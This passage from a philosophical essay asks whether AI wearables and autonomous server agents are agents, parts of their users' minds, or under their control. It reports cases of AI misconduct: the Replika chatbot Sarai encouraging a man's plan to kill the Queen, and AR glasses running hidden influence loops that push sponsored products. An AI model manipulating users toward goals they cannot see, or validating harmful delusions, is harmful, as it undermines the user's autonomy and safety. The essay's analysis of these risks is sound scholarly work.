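- **Autonomy** is the capacity to act without outside direction. At 1, a system automates a single task and a person directly oversees the rest. At 5, it does everything without oversight.
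- **Efficacy** is the effect a system can have on its environment. It combines the size of the effect with whether the environment is simulated, "mediated" or physical. In a mediated environment, the system can affect the outside world only through people.
- **Goal complexity** runs from one simple goal, pursued directly, to goals that the system breaks into many parts and eventually sets for itself.
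- **Generality** runs from a single task to everything that people can do with their minds.

Their scores for existing systems give a rough idea of the two cases. ChatGPT-3.5 in a chat window, which is similar to the glasses, gets 2 for autonomy, 2 for efficacy, 3 for goal complexity and 3 for generality. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, a predecessor of the server program, gets 3, 3, 4 and 3, which is one point higher on everything except generality. A program that works alone for a day should probably get 4 for autonomy. Waymo's driverless car gets 4 for autonomy but only 2 for generality, so a system can be very independent without being able to do many kinds of task.

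Although the scores rise in steps, the definition of a mediated environment contains an all-or-nothing condition that every effect on the physical world must pass through a person. The glasses meet this condition as long as they only talk. The server program does not meet it when it pays a deposit, although a bank transfer is an awkward fit for the scheme's remaining category, "physical", which involves tangible objects.

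Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also mention empowerment, a measure of how far a system can influence its own later inputs. A system that only observes its surroundings scores close to 0 on a scale of 0 to 1. The glasses' score would depend on the woman, because they have no effect on what the camera sees if she ignores them but largely determine it if she goes wherever they suggest. On this measure, a wearer can make her glasses more like an agent by obeying them, even if their software stays the same.

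Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, uses one scale, which she adapted from the levels of automation for cars:

| Level | What the system does | Mirsky's example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Follows a fixed sequence | Factory arm that carries on when a part is missing |
| L1 | Supports a person's actions | Grammar checker that changes nothing without approval |
| L2 | Does well-defined sub-tasks alone | Robot vacuum that needs help with new obstacles |
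| L3 | Acts alone in some conditions and decides when to hand back control | Surgical robot that sutures but calls the surgeon if there is unexpected bleeding |
| L4 | Acts alone continuously, though a person can override it | Warehouse robot in a fenced area |
| L5 | Acts alone in all conditions | Digital agronomist that runs a farm |

The glasses are at L1. The server program is harder to place, because the scale combines how much freedom a system has with how well it recognizes its own limits. Its owner has left it alone for a day but can stop it, which sounds like L4. But L3 already requires a program to notice when it should ask for help, for instance when no hotel under the price limit has enough rooms. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes language-model agents that ran around the clock with email accounts and few restrictions on what they could execute,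 and places them at L2. The agents could send emails and manage files, but they could not reliably tell when a task was beyond them. People also started most of the agents' actions. The software woke each agent every thirty minutes to continue working, but the agents rarely used this to pursue a goal and usually asked for instructions. Bugs in the scheduler may explain part of that. A program can therefore have L4 freedom and L2 judgement, which a single level cannot show.

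Mirsky's L1 is also less strict than it looks. She notes that many grammar checkers now correct errors without asking, yet she describes their autonomy as limited to support. If changing someone's text without asking belongs at L1, glasses that send the woman's messages unless she objects might belong there too. It would be clearer to put the line where Mirsky first draws it, at approval, and to count an autocorrecting keyboard as slightly autonomous.

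### Where the observer draws the boundary

Abel and colleagues argue that none of these tests can give an answer until an observer has made some choices, which they call a reference frame. They go through the conditions that Barandiaran and his co-authors set, splitting the condition about norms into having a goal and adapting in pursuit of it, and find a choice behind each:

1. **The boundary.** A person exploring with a stick can count as ending at her hand or at the tip of the stick.
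2. **The source of the action.** The causal test can find an agent with one set of variables and none with another. Kenton and colleagues say so themselves.
3. **The goal.** Since every system's behaviour fits some goal, the observer needs a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful.
4. **Adaptation.** A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts, and not adaptive if only a change in the rule counts.

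The last item explains the disagreement over whether a frozen model adapts when it reads something new. The first has the largest effect on the comparison between the glasses and the server. If the observer draws the boundary around the model alone, the two cases are the same, because the same file can run in both. If she includes the equipment, one system produces speech and the other sends emails and spends money. If she also includes the people, both cases contain an agent, because the woman and the owner are both agents. Someone who wants to show that the cases do or don't differ in kind can do so by choosing the boundary first.

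Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument and say it still needs a formal definition of frames and a proof. They also call the choices "arbitrary", which is stronger than their examples support. A train's speed depends on whether it is measured from the platform or from another train, but a person about to cross the track has a clear reason to use the speed measured from the platform. Similarly, asking what could happen to the payment account while its owner is asleep sets a boundary that includes the harness and excludes the owner. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest choosing frames by how well they predict and explain. Frame-dependence is therefore a reason to state the boundary, but it doesn't make every boundary equally good for every purpose.

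### Are language models agents?

Much of the dispute over whether language models are agents comes from treating the model alone as the system being tested. Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that a model such as the one behind ChatGPT is not an autonomous agent, because it isn't the product of its own activity, doesn't generate its own goals, and is only partly the source of its conversations. They call it an "interlocutor automaton" and a "library-that-talks". But they also criticize people who dismiss such models as mere statistics for overlooking how much the models can change what people do.

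Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) use a different standard in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, asking whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. On nearly every theory, having these requires internal representations of the world and stable dispositions to act. They think the evidence for representations is good. In one experiment they discuss, researchers trained a small model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. A second program then predicted the state of all 64 squares from the first model's internal activity, with an error rate of only 1.7 per cent. To test whether the model uses these representations, researchers can edit its activity so that it represents a black square as white, then check whether its next moves change to match.

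Goldstein and Levinstein are undecided about whether language models have dispositions to act. A model may write like a cautious investor in reply to one prompt and like a gambler in reply to the next, in which case no single goal explains its output. They found suggestive evidence of planning when models play games, but not enough to settle the matter. Since they first circulated the paper in 2024, agents have worked on one task for hours, but some of their stability comes from the harness, the software that runs the model. The software that Shapira and colleagues used puts the agent's instructions and description of itself back into the model's input at every turn. The program on the server may keep to its price limit all day because it rereads the limit each time.

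*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes current agents as having a learned core, which predicts text, and an engineered runtime, which is another name for the harness. The runtime determines which tools exist, what goes into memory, how often to retry after an error and when to stop. The core has this information only if the runtime writes it into the core's input. The paper calls the boundary between core and runtime the "Cartesian cut", after Descartes' division of mind from body, and contrasts this design with the brain, where prediction, memory and control of the muscles are tightly connected. It also argues that training the core by reinforcement on real tasks does not remove the cut as long as the runtime still controls memory, permissions and stopping.

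This suggests testing the whole program rather than the model alone. Barandiaran and Almendros have a strong case that the model by itself is not an agent. The harness adds a feedback loop, which lets the program sustain an exchange with the world all day. The program still doesn't create itself or choose its ultimate goals, so it fails the strict conditions, but it can count as an agent under the causal test. Small changes to the runtime, such as a different format for tool instructions, can noticeably change what the program does, which suggests that the agency belongs to the combination of model and harness.

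The paper distinguishes three designs by where control sits. In bounded services, like the glasses, people and institutions keep control, and the AI only plans, checks or advises. Cartesian agents, like the server program, divide control between the core and the runtime. In integrated agents, the learned system would take over more of the memory, planning and correction. The paper treats these designs as a spectrum and says developers can shift control gradually.

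### Verdicts

The table leaves the people outside the boundary and includes the equipment.

| Test | Glasses that answer questions | Server program | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors and effectors | Agent | Agent | None |
| Intentional stance | A goal adds little to predictions | A goal predicts well | Degree |
| Three conditions, loose reading | Fails if they never speak first | Agent | Kind, but only if they never speak first |
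| Three conditions, strict reading | Not an agent | Not an agent | None |
| Causal test, running system only | Not an agent with respect to where she walks | Probably an agent | Kind |
| Causal test, including training | Agent if developers train on wearers' reactions | Agent | None in that case |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's dimensions | About 2, 2, 3, 3 | About 4, 3, 4, 3 | Degree, apart from the line around mediated environments |
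| Mirsky's levels | L1 | L2 to L4 | Degree, apart from the line at approval |

The differences in kind come mainly from whether a system adapts what it does to the effects it has, and whether those effects can happen without a person acting or approving. The server program has both properties and the ordinary glasses have neither, which is why the contrast seems so sharp. Some systems have only one. A thermostat heats a room without anyone's approval but doesn't adapt if its heater starts cooling the room instead. Glasses that choose their words to get a woman down a particular street do adapt, but they can't produce that effect unless she walks.

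## When an AI device counts as part of a person's mind

The tests of agency treat the woman and her glasses as two things and assess what each contributes when she turns left. Some philosophers would reject that starting point. A woman's memory is not a separate agent that steers her, because it is part of her. If her glasses are part of her in the same way, she is the only agent. That would also be a simple reason to say the two cases differ in kind, since a program that works on a server while its owner sleeps does not seem to be part of anyone.

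The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers introduced the extended mind thesis in their 1998 paper *The Extended Mind*. Their example was a paper notebook.

### Otto and his notebook

Two people want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he needs to remember in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He looks up the museum, reads that it is on 53rd Street, and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers argued roughly as follows:

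1. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. (Philosophers call this a dispositional belief.)
2. The information in her memory counts as a belief because of what it does. It is there when she needs it, and together with her wish to see the museum it explains where she goes.
3. The note in Otto's notebook does the same for him.
4. Being inside the head makes no difference in itself. If a process would count as cognitive in the brain, it also counts when part of it takes place outside. This is the parity principle.
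5. Otto therefore believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened his notebook, and the notebook is part of his mind.

If the argument works, someone who steals the notebook takes away some of Otto's beliefs, not just something that helps him.

The parity principle lets in too much if nothing limits it. The program on the server compares prices and rules out hotels that are too small. A person who did this in her head would certainly be thinking, so the program's work might count as its owner's thinking even while she is asleep. Clark did not want results like that. As Smart (2017), in *Extended Cognition and the Internet*, recounts, he saw little value in a theory that credited him with knowing everything in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* because he had paid for a set and kept it in his garage. He and Chalmers therefore added conditions:

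- **Constant presence.** The person can rely on having the resource and typically uses it.
- **Easy access.** She can get the information without difficulty when she needs it.
- **Automatic endorsement.** She more or less automatically accepts what she finds, as she would a clear memory, and does not usually scrutinize it as she would another person's opinion.
- **Past endorsement.** The information is there because she consciously accepted it at some earlier time, as Otto did when he wrote down the address.

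Clark and Chalmers were less sure of the past-endorsement condition, because people may acquire some beliefs without consciously accepting them. Clark's later list, which Smart quotes, leaves out this condition.

### What the critics reject

Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa accept that Otto and his notebook are closely coupled, but deny that this makes the notebook part of his mind. One thing can be connected to another without being part of it. A garden hose is useless without the tap, for example, but the tap is not part of the hose. According to Smart, they also hold that merely passing information along does not make something part of the mind, even inside the skull. They regard the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain, as a "mere bus".

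Clark replied that nobody can cleanly separate relaying information from processing it. A neuron does both, and Smart thinks it would be nonsensical to count a neuron's cell body as part of a person's thinking but not the fibre that carries its signal. This is a good reason not to exclude cables just for being cables. But it doesn't answer the main objection, because the fibre matters to thinking only if it belongs to a system that thinks, and the dispute is about whether Otto and the notebook form such a system. The "mere bus" distinction would also, oddly, make the frames of the glasses a weaker candidate for part of the woman's mind than the model in a distant data centre, even though the frames touch her. The frames mostly relay sound and pictures, while the model does the processing.

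Robert Rupert defends the more modest view that thinking is embedded in its surroundings, meaning that it can depend on a tool such as Otto's notebook without the tool being part of the mind. On this view, Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook until he looks it up, and then he believes that the museum is on 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers thought this added an unnecessary step. Nobody explains Inga's walk to the museum by saying that she believed the address was in her memory and then looked it up there, and Otto uses his notebook just as routinely.

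It is hard to see what observation could settle this. In *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025) discuss attempts to do so by separating the parts of a cognitive process from the outside things that affect it. They say that in many cases the same device fits either description. They also report an argument by Robert Clowes, Paul Smart and Richard Heersmink that the biggest open questions about responsibility, privacy and manipulation stay the same whichever description one chooses. If so, someone worried about how the glasses affect the woman can leave this part of the dispute unresolved.

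Dror and Harnad (2008), in *Offloading Cognition onto Cognitive Technology*, object more radically that thinking, knowing and understanding are felt states, and that only something with felt states can have them. They consider a mind spread over a brain and a notebook about as plausible as a headache spread over the United States government. In their view, books, calculators and software extend a person's thinking without becoming part of it, just as a telescope lets an astronomer see further without becoming part of her seeing. The woman's mind would then end where the sound from the speakers reaches her ears.

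Dror and Harnad argue that if a cognitive state need not be felt, nothing distinguishes cognitive states from the states of any other complicated mechanism, and the word "cognitive" has no use. But most people would say Inga knows the museum's address even while she is thinking about lunch and has no feeling about the address. Dror and Harnad could answer that her brain can produce the felt thought later, but Otto's brain can do so too, with the help of his notebook. They concede that people are unaware of the mechanism behind their own thoughts, so that remembering a word and finding it with Google feel much the same. They leave open whether that hidden mechanism might include Google.

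Other philosophers have stopped looking for a yes-or-no answer. Osler (2025), in *Hallucinating with AI*, describes a "second wave" of theorists who dropped the requirement that a tool work like part of the brain. One of their examples is the Globe Theatre in London, where actors used the stage, props and plot diagrams to remember an enormous number of parts. These aids don't resemble a memory in the brain, but the actors could hardly have managed without them. Heersmink holds that tools become integrated into a person's thinking by degrees, along several dimensions. Otto's notebook scores highly on most of them, while a metro map that a tourist uses for a weekend scores low.

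### The glasses, condition by condition

**Constant presence.** The woman puts her glasses on every morning, but they depend on a phone and a network for her information, whereas Otto's is written in the notebook he carries. Smart points out that a phone without a connection is next to useless for this purpose, so the information has to be available as well as the device. On an underground train, the woman may be wearing her glasses but unable to get answers from them.

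This also means that the supposed part of her mind may be thousands of miles away. Smart considers a rule that anything in a mind must be in direct contact with the body, which would exclude everything online. He tests it by imagining that someone's hippocampus, a brain structure needed for memory, is alive in a jar on the other side of the planet and exchanges signals with the rest of her brain over the internet. If she remembers as well as before, it seems arbitrary to say that the hippocampus is no longer part of her mind. Dror and Harnad would similarly count wirelessly connected brain parts as belonging to a spread-out body, but they refuse to count a library. Distance therefore cannot distinguish the glasses from the program on the server, and the two models may even run in the same building.

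Counting online information as part of a person's mind has another awkward consequence, which Smart calls "conjoined minds". If an online record is part of the mind of everyone who relies on it, two people who look up the same museum have overlapping minds. A popular model of AI glasses would produce millions of these overlaps. A defender of this view could accept that, or count as part of a wearer's mind only what is particular to her, such as her calendar and past questions.

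The glasses do well on **easy access**. Smart argues that ordinary web pages are a poor substitute for memory because people have to search through them, whereas a voice assistant told him Charles Darwin's date of birth almost immediately. In another example, a walker holds a leaf up to her headset's camera, and the name of the tree appears in front of her. Smart asks whether she might count as having known the species before she held up the leaf, much as Otto knew the address.

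Whether a device meets the **automatic endorsement** condition depends on the wearer and the question. The woman may accept the date of a church without question but check a claim about her medication. Clark thought that looking things up with Google failed this condition because people evaluate what they find. Smart replies that philosophers cannot know this without empirical evidence, since people may be much less careful online than they ought to be.

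The glasses fail the **past endorsement** condition for the church's date, because the woman had never heard that it dates from 1740. They meet it for the suggestion of Thursday if that suggestion is based on entries she made in her own calendar. The Remembrance Agent of the 1990s, which searched its wearer's old notes and email, would have met this condition much better than glasses that answer from a general model.

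The difference between the church and the calendar is a reason to keep the fourth condition. Without it, a trusting wearer might already believe the date of every church the model can name. Some philosophers accept this "explosion" of beliefs and knowledge. Smart doubts that the wearer would know these dates, at least on the theory that a person knows something only if her own abilities explain why she is right. She did nothing to make the stored dates correct. So the same glasses can count as part of her mind for her appointments, like Otto's notebook, and as only a reference source for everything else, like an encyclopedia in the garage.

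The program on the server does worse, because its activity does not guide its owner's thoughts while she is asleep. It may keep a list of rejected hotels that she later consults as Otto consults his notebook, and that list could become part of her memory. The searching and paying that produced it would not. The dimensions that Osler quotes from Heersmink give a fuller comparison:

| Dimension | Glasses | Server program |
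|---|---|---|
| Flow of information | Back and forth all day | A goal in the morning and a result in the evening |
| Accessibility | A spoken question | A message or a log |
| Durability | Months or years | One task |
| Trust | Varies with the question | High, since nobody checks each step |
| Transparency in use (she attends to the task and not the device) | High while she walks | None while she is asleep |
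| Ease of interpretation | Plain speech | Plain text, but a lot of it |
| Personalization | Her calendar, habits and past questions | Her price limit and accounts |
| Change to her own thinking | Possibly large | Small |

The glasses are more closely integrated than the program on most rows, but the difference is one of degree. The program ranks higher on trust, since the owner trusts it with her money for a whole day. This shows that trust alone doesn't make something part of a mind.

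### The endorsement dilemma

Otto does not check his notebook, but a careful person checks a language model's answers because its mistakes are fluent. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, conclude that by the conditions of 1998, a well-used language model is "consulted, not extended". The woman's glasses are therefore not part of her mind if she checks their answers. If she doesn't, they may qualify, but she will accept their errors as if she had remembered them. Margondai and colleagues call this automatic acceptance the main way that teams of people and AI fail.

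One response is to weaken the condition. The philosopher Kourken Michaelian pointed out that people do not accept their own memories blindly, because other mental processes help determine whether they accept or reject what comes to mind. Even biological memory would fail the condition if it were read strictly. Clark answered, in a passage Smart quotes, that Otto's notebook is subject to the same automatic checks as memory. He meant to rule out only cases in which the person treats the resource as something to examine.

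This supports Otto's case more than the woman's. A faint memory usually feels faint, which gives her a reason to doubt it, but a synthetic voice can give a wrong date as firmly as a right one. Margondai and colleagues cite research from 2024 in which language models mostly gave confidence ratings between 80 and 100 per cent, whether or not their answers were correct. Newer models may rate their confidence more accurately, but unless the voice conveys the uncertainty, her automatic checks have little evidence to use. The glasses could therefore meet Clark's weaker condition even if those checks caught few of the errors.

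José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold took another approach in 2019 with the idea of an AI extender, an AI system so closely coupled to a person's thinking that the person would lose an ability without it. Telakivi and colleagues illustrate it with a taxi driver who always has her navigation app on. She has become very good at getting around the city, but she could hardly navigate without the app. She doesn't question its instructions as long as everything seems to be going well.

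Margondai and colleagues prefer this idea because it doesn't require automatic endorsement. The driver can overrule the app when it sends her towards a closed bridge, and it is still her extender. An observer can also test for an extender by taking the device away, without knowing how carefully she had been listening. But if she fails without the app, the test doesn't show whether the app gave her an ability she never had or she once knew the streets and has forgotten them. The app passes more clearly as her own skill declines. Hernández-Orallo and Vold themselves warned that extenders could cause such atrophy.

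The dilemma is much weaker if something can be part of a mind and still work badly. Human memory is unreliable, and it is still part of the person. Telakivi and colleagues imagine a man called Jari who buys a memory enhancer that sometimes misfires and shows him vivid images of events that never happened. He begins to base his moral decisions on these images. The enhancer could be as well integrated as Otto's notebook and still be bad for him. A defender of the extended mind can therefore accept that unchecked glasses are part of the woman's mind and add that she would be better off if they were not. But the defender cannot cite the extended mind as a reason to trust the glasses.

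### Who opens the notebook

Clark's recent work on language models is mostly about other questions. In his short comment *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), he argues that it is people's basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems that use nonbiological resources, and that recognizing this should change how they think about the threats and promises of AI. *ChatGPT, extended* (Smart, Clowes and Clark, 2025), a longer paper, asks whether a language model could have an extended mind of its own.

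They built Digital Andy, a system that connects a GPT-3.5 model to a database of 58 of Clark's publications, almost a million words. When a user asks a question, an app searches the database for the passages closest in meaning to the question and adds them to the model's input. The model then answers in Clark's manner. Like Otto, the model draws on a store of information outside itself.

The comparison faces two difficulties. One is that the model did fairly well without the database when told to impersonate Clark, so it must have learned something about his work in training. Otto, by contrast, has the address only in his notebook. Smart and colleagues think this matters little as long as the retrieved passages shape the answer. Many people can do long multiplication in their heads, for example, but if they use pencil and paper, the paper still plays its usual role in the calculation.

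The other difficulty, which Smart and colleagues call the agency problem, is more serious. Otto opens his notebook himself because he wants to go to the museum, but Digital Andy never looks anything up. The app receives the question, fetches the passages, calls the model and passes on the reply, so the model could just as well be part of the app's extended system. Smart and colleagues conclude that Digital Andy probably does not have an extended mind, although they disagree among themselves about how much the agency problem matters. They also note that newer models avoid the problem because they can decide when to search.

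The agency problem matters for the woman too. When she asks which street is quieter, she consults the glasses as Otto consults his notebook. When they warn her about a bicycle or recommend a café without her asking, the glasses start the exchange. This makes them seem more like an agent and less like Otto's notebook, which suggests that a device becomes less a part of its wearer as it becomes more of an agent. But memories also come to people unasked, as when a smell brings back the name of a school friend. Starting the exchange may therefore count against a device being part of someone's mind, but it can't rule it out.

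### Whether a part of someone can also be an agent

Hernández-Orallo and Vold's definition of an AI extender rules out one that is itself autonomous. As Telakivi and colleagues explain, an extender is a non-autonomous part of a hybrid, and only the whole hybrid is autonomous. A person A with an extender E forms an extended agent, written A[E], as the woman and her glasses would. If E were an agent in its own right, like a delivery robot, the two would form a collective agent, written A+E, as would the program on the server and its owner.

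The notation is useful, but it doesn't rule out something being both part of a person's mind and an autonomous agent. If glasses that had long been part of a woman's thinking became autonomous, by definition they would stop being an extender, but they might still play the same role in her thinking. Clark and Chalmers saw no objection in principle to a mind that includes other thinkers. They suggested that in an unusually interdependent couple, one partner's beliefs might serve the other as the notebook serves Otto. On this view, a man who keeps track of every family birthday for his wife would be part of her memory, and he would still be an agent. Four harder cases test whether the same could be true of AI.

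#### A thought that a model completes

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2025), in *Generative Midtended Cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, describe cognition as "midtended" when an AI system's contributions become part of a person's intentional creation of something, and she keeps some sense of being its author. They chose the name because this falls between what a person intends from within and what she does with an extension outside her. The paper considers a model in the role of a colleague who supplies a missing word. Someone at a conference can't find the word for what is wrong with the philosopher Gilles Deleuze's writing, a colleague offers "abstruse", and she accepts it because it is what she wanted to say.

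Whether an AI device counts as part of a person's mind depends on how finely its contributions mix with her own. Asking a chatbot for a whole email is more like conversation, because she and the system exchange finished pieces of text. A system that supplies the next word while she is writing a sentence acts before she has fully formed her intention. An implant might mix at the finest level, by intervening in the activity of her neurons, but Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo regard this as still mostly out of reach. They think older theories of the extended mind cannot account for this kind of mixing, because those theories assume that the material a person works with is passive. Clay resists a potter's hands, but it does not anticipate their next movement and change shape to match.

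Like Barandiaran and Almendros, they deny that the model is an autonomous agent, because the purposes that shape its output are human. If that is right, the model in midtended cognition is part of someone's intention without being an agent.

One of their own examples makes it hard to accept that this is true of every system. A woman in a restaurant has ordered fish on a hot day and is about to name a white wine when her AI glasses whisper the name of one whose maker has paid for the promotion. She might have chosen it herself if she had noticed it on the list, but she might equally have chosen either of two others. She orders the one she hears and feels that the choice was hers.

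Suppose the glasses also learn from what she orders, and change the timing or the wording of their whispers when a wine does not sell. They would then pass the causal test of agency with respect to her order, while also supplying part of her intention as it forms. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo could still deny that the glasses are agents in their stricter sense. But in the sense that matters to someone who wants to know why she ordered that wine, the glasses are both an agent and part of her thinking. (The company that sells the promotion is an agent on almost any definition.)

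#### A person as part of the machine's mind

Philosophers normally ask which objects belong to a person's extended mind. Smart also argues the reverse, that a machine's cognition can extend to include a person. Phones and wearables connect in both directions, so an online system can use the person while she uses it. Smart calls this "human-extended machine cognition" and mentions citizen-science projects and other systems in which designers make people part of a machine's processing.

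The program on the server could do this with its owner. If it can't tell from a photograph whether a hall would seat eighty people, it can send her the picture, wait for her answer and carry on. A blind person can already do something similar with VizWiz, which Smart describes as a phone system that passes photographs to other people, who describe them in nearly real time. If the owner is easy to reach and the program accepts her answers without checking them, she would meet the conditions of presence, access and automatic endorsement for the program, as Otto's notebook does for Otto.

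Smart admits that critics may deny machines have any cognition to extend. If they do have some, the owner is part of the program's thinking but still an agent, because she can refuse to answer, give a false answer or switch the program off. Her part in the process does not show that the system is an extension of her. She might answer forty questions a day without knowing what they are for, much like Licklider's leftover workers.

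#### An instrument that seems like a companion

In December 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail spent weeks telling a chatbot called Sarai about his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had created Sarai with Replika, an app for AI companions. Chail, whom Osler describes as clinically delusional, believed he was a trained assassin. Sarai assured him that he was "well trained" and that his plan could work. He went to Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow.

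Osler thinks a chatbot like Sarai has two functions at once. It helps a person store and develop their thoughts, as a notebook does, and it is also a "quasi-Other", which the user experiences as someone to talk to. When a couple remember a holiday together, they add details and also confirm to each other that this is how things were. A notebook cannot give that confirmation, because it only contains what its owner wrote in it, but Chail could feel that he was getting it from Sarai.

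For this to happen, Chail only had to treat Sarai as an agent, whether or not it was one. Sarai seems to have been more effective as a part of his thinking because it appeared separate from him. If he had recognized that its reply repeated his own beliefs, it would not have confirmed them. A pleasant voice in the glasses that says "good choice" could affect the woman similarly, though usually with much less at stake. Seeming to be a separate agent and being closely integrated with a person can therefore reinforce each other.

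#### Organizations

Companies and committees have parts that are agents, and some philosophers count the whole as an agent too. Christian List and Philip Pettit defend this view in *Group Agency* (2011). They think an organization is an agent if it has something like beliefs and goals and acts on them in a reasonably coherent way. They also argue that its beliefs can differ from those of its members, because majority voting can produce a contradiction.

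Suppose that a committee of three has agreed to book a hall only if it is both affordable and big enough:

| Member | Affordable? | Big enough? | Book it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member is consistent, but a majority holds that the hall meets each requirement, and a majority also holds that the committee should not book it. To act coherently, the committee has to overrule a majority on at least one question. If it votes only on the two requirements and follows the rule, it will book a hall that two of its three members think it should not book. It is therefore reasonable to attribute the decision to the committee, although it consists entirely of people with their own views.

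Dror and Harnad would object that a group of collaborators is not a single thinker, because the group feels nothing. But List and Pettit's account of group agency does not depend on feeling. A company can sign a lease and keep to it without feeling anything. The two positions conflict only if agency requires felt states, and the usual tests of agency do not include them.

A member of a committee is both an agent and a part of the committee, but not a part of another person's mind. The program on the server is more like a committee member than like Otto's notebook. The program and its owner resemble a very small firm in which she sets the policy and it does the buying, so it could be part of the firm without being part of her.

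#### Part of the thinking and part of the agent

An AI device can be both part of a person's mind and an agent. The causal test of agency concerns how a system responds to its own effects, whereas Clark and Chalmers look at how a person uses it. A system could meet both standards, and the glasses that sell wine come close. The program that pays a deposit at three in the morning is outside its owner's mind only because it contributes nothing to her thinking at that hour, not because it is an agent. Belonging to a mind is therefore a poor basis for treating the two cases as different in kind, and on Heersmink's account it is a matter of degree.

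Telakivi and colleagues distinguish being part of a person's cognitive processes from being part of her as the agent who acts, which helps explain why the two ideas seem opposed. They imagine a man called Riku who cannot read other people's emotions and wears a helmet that reads them for him. He uses this information to decide how to behave, and they count the helmet as part of what makes him able to act well. They also imagine Reko, who lets an assistant on his phone and wearables plan his days, draft his messages and tell him which tasks to drop. After a while he feels that he is no longer in charge of his decisions. The assistant may be more closely integrated with Reko's thinking than the helmet is with Riku's, but they treat it as something that suppresses the agent, since Reko's choices now come from the device.

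## What it means for the wearer to be in control

Reko feels that he is no longer in charge of his decisions, yet he could still ignore his assistant or leave his phone in a drawer. Whether he has lost control depends on what control means. The word covers at least four powers:

- **Setting the goal.** The wearer decides what the system is supposed to achieve.
- **Choosing among options.** The system offers several and she picks one.
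- **Vetoing.** She can stop a particular action before it happens.
- **Taking the device off.** She can end the arrangement altogether.

A wearer can have some of these without the others, as a few variations on the glasses show. The last row gives the program on the server for comparison.

| Arrangement | Sets the goal | Chooses among options | Can veto | Can take it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She asks the way to the station and hears one route | Yes | No | Yes, at every corner | Yes |
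| She asks for a café and hears three names, all of them advertisers | Partly | Yes, among the three | Yes | Yes |
| The glasses answer her colleague's messages and she hears about it in the evening | Yes | No | No | Yes, but the messages have gone |
| Her employer makes her wear the glasses, which offer two orders for loading a van | No | Yes | No | Not without risking her job |
| The server program books a venue while its owner sleeps | Yes | No | No | She can shut it down when she wakes |

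A wearer may have only weak control over an AI even when she has a way to stop it. If she has ten seconds to stop a message, she can do so at her desk, but probably not while she is crossing a road. A taxi driver who cannot find her way without her app can switch it off only by giving up work for the day. And if a pair of smart glasses has already passed a request for a venue to a server, putting the glasses back in their case does not stop the program running there.

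People can also keep some control in a conversation that the AI seems to lead. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) reports that 11 of the 22 participants who chatted with a system called Day deliberately tested it. One made up a story about Spider-Man as a Confederate president, then went back to normal conversation in later sessions to see whether Day would question it. Participants also held back and enforced boundaries, even when they felt that Day was pushing the conversation forward.

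The power to set the goal, seemingly the most important of the four, gives the wearer little control if the system has shaped what they want. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) argues that AI systems far more intelligent than people would probably find ways to change what people choose. That is a strong claim about hypothetical machines, but smart glasses could have a milder effect of the same kind. If the glasses mention a gym every morning for a month, the woman may eventually ask them to book her a session. She has set the goal, though she might not have thought of it without them.

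### Rosenberg's two loops

Rosenberg (2026), who built an early augmented-reality system at a US Air Force laboratory, argues in a short essay that people should stop calling worn AI a tool. A tool amplifies what a person puts in, as a bicycle turns pedalling into speed while the rider stays in control. A worn assistant also takes in what the wearer does, but it returns some of its output to her as advice. This forms a feedback loop around her, which Rosenberg thinks makes it hard to know who is in control.

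In *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, Rosenberg (2026) draws on control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with keeping a system near a target. The argument starts with a thermostat. A homeowner sets a temperature, a thermometer measures the room, and the thermostat turns the heater on or off depending on the difference. The thermometer then measures the room again as it warms or cools.

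Rosenberg then replaces the house with a person. The camera and microphones replace the thermometer, the AI replaces the thermostat, and the voice in her ear replaces the heater. The target is an "influence objective", such as getting her to enter a particular shop. The system tries to influence her, detects her reaction, adjusts its tactics and repeats until it reaches the objective. In one of his examples, a man's glasses add a simulated couple to a coffeehouse, and he overhears them talking about their new car. They talk about performance when he shows more interest in the engine, and they drop the sound system when it bores him.

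A cyclist is in a loop too, which complicates the contrast with a bicycle. She sees the road, compares her position with where she wants to be, turns the handlebars, and looks again. Psychologists have long described behaviour this way. *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) cites Powers, who treated behaviour as the control of perception. The cyclist's loop differs from Rosenberg's in who sets the target and who does the controlling. She controls her own loop, whereas in Rosenberg's the system controls the wearer.

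The cyclist sets her own target. With the glasses, there are at least three possibilities:

- **The wearer sets it.** A runner asks for help keeping a steady pace, and the glasses speak up when her footsteps slow.
- **The maker sets it.** The company wants people to use the glasses for more minutes a day, so the system learns which remarks keep her talking.
- **An advertiser sets it.** A café pays for customers, and the system tries different ways of getting her through the door.

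A wearer might hear "There's a nice café at the next corner" whether the assistant is helping her or influencing her. In the VentureBeat article *What if the real risk of AI isn't deepfakes but daily whispers*, Rosenberg warns that wearers may not notice when an assistant switches from one to the other.

The glasses control the runner's pace, but she can change the target if she finds the pace too hard. She therefore controls the outer of two nested loops. She loses that control if an advertiser sets a target that she can neither see nor change. Rosenberg's proposals largely fit this distinction. He would forbid closed loops that try to talk a wearer into anything she has not explicitly asked for help with. He would allow them for some medical, health and educational purposes, case by case and only if she opts in.

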